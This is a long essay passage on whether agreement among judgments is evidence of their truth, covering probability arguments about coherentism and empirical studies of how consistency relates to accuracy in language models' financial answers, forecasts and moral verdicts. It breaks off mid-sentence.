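| Initial chance that all three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all are true after reports with r = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chance that all are true after reports with r = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

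The first set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are less reliable, and the second when they are more reliable. More reliable witnesses rarely make two or three mistakes at once, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is less likely in the second set. With less reliable witnesses, two mistakes are also a serious risk, and they are much more likely in the second set.

Suppose a measure of coherence is based only on what the claims are and how likely they are to be true together. If it ranks the first set as more coherent, it gives the wrong answer about which set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are reliable, and if it ranks the second set higher, it gives the wrong answer when they are less reliable. Bovens and Hartmann suspect the mistake is assuming that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent.

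Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 using only two witnesses who make the same claim, while varying how likely the claim was to begin with. An example in his earlier paper shows why that initial likelihood matters. Two people who independently say that a dog died of witchcraft agree more than two people who name different causes, one cancer and the other pneumonia. But the dog is still more likely to have had both diseases than to have died of witchcraft.

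Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, list several ways to resist these results. One is to count two sets as equally coherent whenever their order reverses like this. Another is to compare sets only when each claim in one is initially as likely as the matching claim in the other. They knew of no counterexample to the rule under that restriction. They also point out that the results depend on a particular definition of a witness's reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that defenders who hold more and more things equal may end up making the rule true by definition.

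The rule may also hold most of the time. According to the same encyclopedia, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the well-known measures of coherence, greater coherence usually went with greater probability. So coherence can still be a clue to truth, but the theorems mean that to work out how likely a set of moral views is to be true, you also need some idea of how reliable the judgments in it are.

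### Huemer's change of mind

Huemer later decided that his 1997 proof did not refute coherentism. He explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* that the independence assumption was meant to rule out witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker assumption is enough: once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to assert it if A is true than if A is false.

Suppose two witnesses each say "yes" half the time, whether or not a claim A is true. They always give the same answer if A is true, but each tosses a separate coin if A is false. Neither witness has any credibility alone, but two yeses are twice as likely if A is true as if it is false, so they raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.67. This example also fits Lewis's own definition of independence, which covered only the case where the claim is false.

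But two "no" answers would also raise the probability of A to 0.67. Huemer noticed that his weaker assumption always leads to this kind of result, and thought coherentists would not want it, so he also changed the other assumption. A witness now lacks credibility if the probability of A stays the same when that witness asserts A and the other doesn't.

These assumptions are compatible with agreement making A more likely, and they avoid the problem with the two noes. But they also imply that the first witness's report raises the probability of A before you hear from the second. If the second witness agrees, A is more likely than it was at the start, and if not, it is as likely as it was at the start, so the average of the two is higher than the starting probability. Huemer has found a consistent description of coherentism, but not a way for agreement to help when each judgment alone provides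 no evidence. He still finds coherentism implausible.

### Agreement as a sign of a reliable judge

Coherence might be better evidence that witnesses are reliable than that any one thing they say is true. Jurors seem to use it this way, since experiments have found that people consider a witness less credible if the testimony is inconsistent. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, prove that when witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, greater coherence on Shogenji's measure makes it more likely that they are reliable. Schubert had already proved that no measure of coherence has this property in every situation.

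The all-or-none case resembles that of a single judge, because all of a judge's verdicts come from the same mind. Suppose a judge considers a case in ten different ways and is either sound, with a 0.9 chance of being right each time, or guessing. If you think these equally likely beforehand and all ten answers agree, the judge is more than 99% likely to be sound.

But that result assumes that an unreliable judge guesses. A judge could instead have warped values and a 0.9 chance of being wrong each time. If the judge is equally likely at the start to be sound, guessing or warped, ten matching answers practically rule out guessing but leave the judge exactly as likely to be warped as sound. So agreement is good evidence against noise, but it can't help rule out a systematic error that would have produced the same agreement.

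Wheeler and Scheines argue in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation* that whether coherent evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the causal relationships between the evidence and the hypothesis. So before relying on agreement among moral judgments, we should ask what made them agree.

### Are one person's moral judgments independent?

Sometimes judgments agree because the person has made them agree. Reflective equilibrium works this way, which is close to what Lewis said witnesses must not do. Suppose six of your ten slightly reliable judgments count against an act and four count in its favour, making the act 69% likely to be wrong. If you then reconsider the four and bring them into line, all ten will count against the act, but without new evidence the probability is still 69%, not 98%. To use coherence as evidence, you need to know how well the judgments fitted together before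 you adjusted them.

Judgments can also agree because they have a common cause. Suppose your upbringing favors the right answer on 60% of moral questions, and each of your intuitions about a case follows your upbringing 90% of the time. None of the intuitions is a copy of another. But however many of them agree that an act is wrong, they can't make it more than 60% likely that the act is wrong, because they are evidence only of which answer your upbringing favors. Daniels's independence constraint would not detect this problem, just as it would not detect it in the two beliefs Oona learned from her father.

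Agreement with people from other cultures is better evidence, because they had different upbringings. But all humans share an evolutionary history. Peter Singer has argued that harming someone at close quarters, as in pushing the hiker, seems so much worse than doing it with a switch because, for most of that history, people could only hurt one another at close quarters. If he is right, the number of people who object to pushing is weaker evidence that it is wrong than it seems.

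*Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection* (Hayward 2017) examines a more sweeping argument by Sharon Street. Street argues that evolution shaped our basic values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If there are moral facts that don't depend on our attitudes, they didn't influence this process, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. Street thinks reflection can't help, because it tests some of our moral judgments against others with the same origin. She compares this to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

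Hayward thinks Street goes too far. We explain why our eyes are reliable by assuming that the world is roughly as it looks. If we may also assume that morality has something to do with cooperation and concern for others, we can explain why evolution would have given us some true moral beliefs. But it would have given us false ones too. Favouring relatives unfairly was useful, and our ancestors often considered it legitimate, while a commitment to global justice would have been a handicap. Culture has been no more dependable, since different societies have developed moral codes that can't all be right. Hayward concludes that our starting judgments are partly true and partly false.

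Street puts our moral judgments in the third or fourth row of the table. On Hayward's view, individual judgments could be somewhat reliable, but their common causes still put them far from the first row.

### Judgments that come from reasoning

Realists reply that evolution and culture are not the only influences on moral beliefs. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon argue that philosophers' considered judgments also come from reasoning, which is a reason to trust them. We can do advanced mathematics even though evolution didn't equip us for it, and we don't dismiss a proof because the mathematician's brain evolved for other purposes. Similarly, if someone who cares only about neighbours comes to believe that a stranger's pain matters as much, because distance doesn't make pain milder, the usefulness of caring for neighbours doesn't explain that conclusion.

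Judgments like this one are the most likely to count as independent evidence, especially when people reach them against their own interests or the customs of their society. But an argument for such a judgment still depends on its premises. Hayward accepts that reasoning works in mathematics partly because it is hard to think of a false mathematical belief that would have helped our ancestors. False moral beliefs could easily have helped them. We also can't safely start from whichever moral premises seem most plausible, since a medieval samurai who did that would have chosen premises about honour. Hayward adds that concern for distant strangers might be a by-product of traits that evolved for life in small groups, which would explain the belief without making it true or false.

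Hayward also objects to coherence itself. Reasoning can expose contradictory beliefs, which can't all be true, but few of our moral beliefs strictly contradict one another. There can be both a reason to lie and a reason not to, and liberty and equality can both matter even though each looks suspect when judged by the other. Philosophers who look for a simple system without such conflicts are assuming that the moral truth is simple and free of conflict. Parfit thought it would be a tragedy if no single principle captured all of morality, but Hayward replies that an unpleasant view can still be true.

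This objection is strongest against realists who think moral facts are neither natural facts nor dependent on us. It is also stronger against grand theories than against small corrections. There can be reasons both to stay on the call and to leave it, but if exactly one of these is right, a judge who rejects both has made a mistake. Reasoning can also correct false factual beliefs. A slaveholder who claims that slaves don't love their children is wrong about something anyone can observe, and theories about how morality evolved give us no reason to doubt the correction.

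### Are one AI model's verdicts independent?

The content of reports doesn't by itself determine how much their agreement is worth. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* shows this by comparing one witness who says something twice with two witnesses who each say it once. The content is the same in both cases, but only the agreement between two witnesses gives you a reason for extra confidence. Asking an AI model about the same case ten times is like asking one witness ten times, so agreement among its answers doesn't give you that reason.

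If the model's answers vary at random, asking ten times shows its usual verdict more clearly than asking once. But if its usual verdict on such questions is right 60% of the time, its answers can justify at most 60% confidence, however many you collect. The same limit applies to intuitions that come from a person's upbringing. Rewording the question or asking the model to take the victim's point of view removes some sources of error, but not those learned in training that affect every version of the question.

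Asking models from several companies is more like asking several people who grew up with many of the same books. The models learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers often train them towards similar ideas of a good answer. If most of that text reflects the same moral mistake, the models may all repeat it without copying one another. To measure how much different models' mistakes overlap, researchers need questions with known answers.

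Parfit and Scanlon's reply could also apply to a model. When a model gives an argument for its verdict, people can check the steps and look for evidence about the factual premises instead of taking the model's word for them. They still have to judge the moral premises, and if they do so by asking the model, they are relying on the same source again.

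## How well consistency predicts correctness where answers are known

Exam questions have answer keys, and most forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong. Researchers can ask a judge such a question in several ways, see how often the answers agree, and then check whether they were right. The results can't be applied directly to ethics, but they show how closely consistency and accuracy are related when both can be measured.

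### Why most errors can be consistent

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) took 200 questions from each of four financial tests. Three of the tests are multiple-choice, and the fourth requires calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, and made three variants of each kind. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants. Each of the 23,170 observations records whether the model was right and how much its answers to a question and that question's variants agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 or more counted as consistent.

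| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The odds of error were about eight times higher when the answers were inconsistent. Yet 60% of the errors were consistent.

Inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong, but most wrong answers were consistent because the models were consistent 90% of the time. In a typical 1,000 observations, 103 are inconsistent and 35 of those are wrong, while 897 are consistent and 52 of those are wrong. Discarding every inconsistent answer would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would remove 68 right answers along with the 35 wrong ones.

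Zhang and colleagues emphasise that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. This follows largely from how they scored consistency. On a multiple-choice question, one dissenting answer out of four lowers the score to about 0.59, so only unanimous answers reach 0.8. The 942 identical errors equal the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice tests, and the other 271 equal the number on the calculation test. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that the rate of consistent errors hardly changed when they raised the cut-off from 0.6 to 1. Still, rewording the question again won't reveal a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

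### Agreement on repeated questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) looked at stability instead. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people asked three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model now well behind the best, each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The others came from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

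Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and correlated it with whether the most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlations ran from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 would mean agreement was useless for ranking the questions and 1 would mean it ranked them perfectly. None of the correlations was strong enough to justify trusting an answer just because the model kept repeating it.

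The correlations were 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME but only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. The two tests differ in many ways, but this is what you would expect if agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when there are more possible wrong answers.

The most consistent model, the full-size GPT-4.1, was slightly less accurate overall on GPQA than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On the same questions, mini reached that level 62% of the time, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Ding suspects that training after pretraining can make a model settle on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

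Accuracy can also improve while consistency stays the same. When mini was told to reason step by step, it still reached 80% agreement on GPQA 59% of the time, but the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%.

Some of the stability came from the models' preference for certain positions in the list of options, regardless of content. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and asked them again. Mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and the full-size model's did on 56%.

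Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop asking. A rule that stopped once the answers converged needed 60% fewer answers and was just as accurate. This makes sense because agreement among a model's answers is more direct evidence of what it would answer next than of what is true.

### Errors that different models share

Asking a different model doesn't always correct a consistent mistake, because both models may get the same case wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 shared observations. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of them, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

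The 45 seems to be the expected number of shared errors of any kind, and the models shared 282 of those, so the excess may be larger than it looks. But the calculation treats every question as equally hard, which can make the expected number too low. If nobody misses 90 of 100 questions, and two models each have an independent 50% chance of failing each of the other ten, then each model gets 5% wrong on average. A calculation that ignores difficulty predicts 0.25 shared errors, but the true expected number is 2.5, even though the models share no misconception. The 4,264 observations also include several versions of the same questions, so one hard question can add several shared errors to the count.

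A better test is whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, since a question's difficulty alone doesn't favour any particular mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, adjusting for each model's bias towards certain answer letters.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
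| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

The first two results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the third could be. The numbers are small, but models from rival companies seem to share particular mistakes, as you would expect if they learned from many of the same texts.

The answer key may also be wrong on some questions. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and on one question they all answered D where the key has B. Ding thinks that a minority of GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. If so, some "consistent errors" are correct answers, and agreement predicts correctness slightly better than the figures show.

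### When the more consistent models made more mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a case where greater consistency went with lower accuracy. The study tested whether ten models apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they judge it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers its own question. A model can write the new question correctly and still pick one of the old options.

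They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, such as giving sensible advice but leaving out when to seek urgent care. The comparison covered 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, and adjusted for each model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, each increase of 0.1 was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, with a margin of error from about 1% to 24%.

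This doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it a worse doctor. The pattern appeared only when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models with each other. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not noticeably more prone to mistakes (p = 0.66). So the evidence is a comparison of ten models, which also differ in age, size and training. The pattern also became much weaker when they left out one of the twelve tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then assesses it.

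The way Mancoridis and Hitzig measured consistency may also explain part of the result. A model usually scores well by confirming that its earlier output meets the requirement, so a model that tends to say "yes" to everything will look consistent. Such a model may also approve medical advice that leaves out a warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this habit from real consistency. They also point out that they measured how often models repeat mistakes from a particular list, rather than how often models go wrong in general.

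### Forecasts that obey the laws of probability

The best evidence in favour of consistency comes from forecasting. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested structural consistency with ten rules of probability. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, you can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. You collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, so you make money whoever wins. The paper used the size of this guaranteed profit as one of its two measures of inconsistency.

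They compared these measures with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. When they combined all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. A standard test of general knowledge was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55.

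Correlations for individual rules ranged from 0.92 to −0.36. One of the best predictors was the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. The simplest rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1, predicted accuracy well on questions from prediction markets, but on questions drawn from news articles, forecasters who followed it more closely tended to be less accurate. A forecaster can satisfy that rule without knowing anything by always answering 50%, but it is harder to satisfy many different rules at once without a good understanding of the world.

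These correlations also come from comparing forecasters with one another, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, they built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions until the answers agree. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

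Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They trained a small model to improve GPT-5.1's forecasts on groups of related questions, giving it each forecast and the reasoning behind it. The training penalised three things about equally: a poor Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known, violations of the rules of probability, and large departures from the original forecasts. They then compared the model with other methods on later questions.

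| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about sums |
|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes, rules and reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that produced perfect consistency were the least accurate of the four, and one was less accurate than the unadjusted forecasts. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain seems to have come from re-examining the evidence in response to the contradiction.

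They illustrate the problem with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, since anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. Changing to these improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

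Even in the second case, the repair reduces the total squared error from 400 to 250, because the forecasts were off by 0 and 20 points and are now off by 5 and 15. The total always falls when you move to the nearest set of forecasts that obeys the rules, provided that the truth obeys them too. This guarantee covers only the total, so the forecast you care about may still get worse. It also depends on being able to move an answer part of the way, which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow.

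Repairing inconsistent answers works best when mistakes are few and scattered. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) took correct comparisons of the US states' positions, reversed some at random, and looked for the order that best fitted the resulting set. They recovered almost the true order when there were few reversals, and the errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of reversals. Random mistakes are easy to find because they contradict the correct comparisons.

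A systematic mistake may not cause any contradictions. Lin and colleagues noticed that many models get east and west wrong when they compare negative longitudes such as −82° and −91°. A model that always made this mistake would produce a consistent mirror image of the country, with New York west of California, so there would be no contradiction to repair.

### Coherence as a training signal

If correct answers tend to fit together, researchers might be able to train a model without labeling which answers are correct. An early attempt was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It searches inside a model for a signal that behaves like a belief, in that its values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many other signals also pass this test. A signal for "most people would agree with this"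 would pass about as well as one for "this is true". The method also can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because the values still add up to 1 if you swap every "true" and "false".

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. They wanted labels that not only avoid contradiction but also make each other predictable. For a set of examples x with labels y, their score is:

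U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a pretrained model gives to one label after seeing all the others, and α sets how much predictability counts. The algorithm, called internal coherence maximization, searches for a high score in four steps:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
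3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on, and return to step 2.

The occasional backward step stops the search from getting stuck on a mediocre set of labels. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the labels it has chosen.

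One of the paper's examples uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Logical consistency requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Predictability counts against the two mixed sets, which favour either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code. The other two sets favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating, and to choose between them the model has to rely on what it already associates with the word "harmless".

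The table shows the models' accuracy after training, in per cent. For contrast-consistent search, it shows the best result from any layer of the model, with the "true" and "false" labels the right way round.

| Task | Trained on coherent labels | Trained on supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
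| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 | not tested |

The supplied labels were correct answers, except in the third task, where they were the judgments of individual people and the answer key was a majority vote of four other people. Coherent labels did about as well as correct ones, even though the method is given no answers. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

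The blog task also included a small test of human consistency. Five people judged which of two posts a man had written. They never contradicted themselves, and they were right 60% of the time.

The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's training would lead it to connect good poems with the sun. The method can also find labels that fit together for a bad reason. When they removed the penalty for contradictions from the task about helpful replies, the method almost always gave every example the same label, which makes each label very easy to predict.

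Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why training on coherence works. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability a pretrained model assigns to the whole set. Nobody supplies the answers during this training, but it brings out the extensive knowledge the model gained in pretraining. Their proof guarantees more accuracy the closer the pretrained model's expectations are to the truth. They compare the process to reflective equilibrium, but the comparison does not answer Brandt's question, because the result depends on how good the starting point is.

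Even with a perfect starting point, the most coherent answers are not always individually the most likely to be right. In an example adapted from Qiu and colleagues, someone has a 30% chance of putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and otherwise never uses it. Mustard on burgers has a 35% chance, as does ketchup on fries, but the chance of both together is only 17.5%. The most coherent guess is mayonnaise for both. That pair is the most likely to be entirely right, but it averages 0.6 correct answers out of two, while mustard and ketchup average 0.7.

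Pushing for coherence can also lead a model to poor answers. Qiu and colleagues had a small model answer 100 school maths problems repeatedly, using its other answers as examples. In early runs, it sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. They reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original model. Accuracy then rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, and from about 30% to 40% on problems outside the set.

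### What carries over to moral questions

The arithmetic behind the 60% figure applies to any judge. If a model's verdict stays the same under rewording in nine out of ten moral cases, most of its mistakes may be in those nine. A verdict that changes with the wording is still worth checking.

The eightfold difference in the odds doesn't carry over to moral judgment. The models that took the financial tests were right 91% of the time, so their usual answer was probably right. A moral judge's usual answer may be wrong, as Dmitri's was, and then consistency makes the judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone who wants to rely on consistency in a new field to first count the consistent errors in a small sample with known answers. In ethics, the nearest thing to such a sample is a set of cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as torturing animals for fun. A model is least likely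 to get those cases wrong, so they would reveal little about its verdicts on euthanasia.

The guarantee about moving to the nearest consistent forecasts could help with moral judgments that come in degrees, such as fines or compensation. But it holds only if the right answers obey the rule you impose. People dispute moral rules, including the rule that "morally better than" is transitive, while nobody doubts that a candidate who wins by 5% also wins by at least 1%. If the rule is false, enforcing it can move the judgments away from the truth.

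Training on coherence carries over least safely to moral questions. Researchers can check whether the ideas about maths that a model absorbed from its training text were sound, but on moral questions the same method would bring out whatever moral outlook that text makes most predictable. A model that had read only the newspapers and sermons of Twain's Missouri could label cases about property, theft and runaway slaves so that every label followed from the others, and still conclude that Huck should hand Jim over.

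## What happens to moral judgment when an AI model is made more consistent

AI models' moral verdicts could be much more consistent. In early 2026, Wasson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick to compare pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and say which was morally worse. Each set of descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, giving 21 pairs. With six sets of differing severity, two orders of presentation and five models, they had 60 sets of answers to check for transitivity.

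In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking from worst to least bad. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce such a ranking only about once in 400 tries. But only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, passed when Wasson and colleagues required the model to follow its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

Swapping which description came first also changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Of the four results that stayed the same, three came from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek.

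A ranking can even come from the order in which a test lists the options. If a test always lists physical harm before unfairness and unfairness before disloyalty, a model that always picks the first option will seem to rank the three in that order. Swapping the options will reverse its ranking. So a transitive set of answers is weak evidence that a model is weighing moral values.

All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method relies on the probability of the first word of the answer. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings steadier. They also had to exclude Anthropic's Claude models, for which these probabilities aren't available.

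### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers before describing its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as in most people's rankings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

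Invented figures for three wrongs, A, B and C, show how this can happen. Each cell in the table gives the probability that a model makes the judgment at the top of the column.

| | A is worse than B | B is worse than C | A is worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first set, the model's usual answers form a cycle in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. In the second set, the cycle runs the other way. In the average, A ranks as worst and C as least bad, although neither set fits any ranking.

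Averaging over the two orders is still useful if you want to know how the model would answer without a pull towards the first option, because it cancels that pull. Averaging over six sets of different wrongs is harder to justify, because a model may have good reason to rank one set differently from another. The people who had rated the descriptions for severity also found the physical harm worse than the disloyalty in every set, so the four models may agree about these particular examples rather than about harm and loyalty in general.

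### Changing the story or the question

The stories that van Nuenen and Sachdeva took from Reddit are longer and more like the problems people bring to a chatbot. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, gave one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other person was, both were, nobody was, or more information was needed. The table shows how often changing the story or the question changed the verdict.

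| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (share of stories where three repeats did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different place or time of day | 7.5% |
| Added remarks meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
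| No instructions, so that the model gave free advice | 55.0% |

The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, so moving the instructions there gives the model no new information about the quarrel.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of small edits as no larger than noise. This slightly understates the effect, because one new answer would differ from the majority of three less often than three answers would disagree with each other. For GPT-4.1, small edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, while the three repeated answers disagreed on only 3.9% of stories.

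The last three rows probably exaggerate the effect of the instructions compared with the effect of the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured them on a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, so verdicts that blame both people or nobody, which are the easiest to change, were more common than in the stories as a whole. The 55% also includes mistakes in sorting free advice into five categories. A model did the sorting, and two people who tried it on 100 replies agreed on only 66% of them.

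Even so, small changes could reverse a verdict. One narrator had questioned his or her girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her very anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator. The narrator's behavior was the same, although a reader might take the new sentence as a sign of arrogance.

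### What repetition would not remove

If all these changes were noise, they would go about equally in both directions. The sample for the last three rows began with equal numbers of verdicts blaming and clearing the narrator. But when the instructions changed, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming to clearing and only 395 went the other way. When the models gave free advice, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Asking for free advice ten times and taking the most common verdict would not remove this leaning.

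Huang measured several such leanings separately in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and more than a million trials. The models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, which are newer than those in the other experiments, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. Each leaning was scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no leaning. Every model showed at least one.

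Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall pull, −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model leaned by 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed.

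More reasoning reduced some of these pulls. It cut GPT-5.6-Luna's leaning towards agreement from 0.42 to 0.22, and Claude Opus 5 had only small pulls of every kind at its highest reasoning setting. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, changing the demographic group of the people in a story changed DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict in three scenarios out of ten without reasoning and one out of ten with it, but that is too few scenarios to be sure reasoning helped. Four older reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

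Huang also explains why the same pull matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose you ask about a course of action in two opposite ways. The chance that the model favours it is:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the course of action when it can give a rating on a scale, m is how strongly the wording sways its answer, and s is how gradually it moves from "no" to "yes" as θ rises. The sign is plus for one way of asking and minus for the other.

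Suppose m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. In a close case (θ = 0.1), the model favours the course 88% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. In a clear case (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99.6% and 92%. The wording biases the model equally in both cases, but it usually changes the verdict only in the close one.

A model can become more consistent in two ways. The wording can influence it less, or its views can become extreme enough that the same influence no longer changes the verdict. The second way removes the visible inconsistency, but extreme views aren't necessarily more accurate than moderate ones.

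In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked 22 models about each dilemma 60 times, using three forms of question and both orders of the options, to average out most of the noise before measuring which way each model leaned. They then added context that might make breaking a moral rule more tempting, by spelling out the good it would do, describing the suffering it would relieve, or changing a stranger in need to a relative. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

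It isn't obviously an error for a model's verdict to change with context. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of context moved opinion in the same direction by 8 to 12 points. Many people think you may do more for your own child than for a stranger, so a model that ignored the relationship would seem to overlook something that matters. It is harder to defend changing a verdict because somebody's screams were described as "terrified". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a leaning towards inaction, and whether that is an error is similarly disputed.

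### Training a model on its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most direct experiment on the link between consistency and accuracy. They trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, to argue better about moral dilemmas, in the hope that it would then judge better. The training had four steps:

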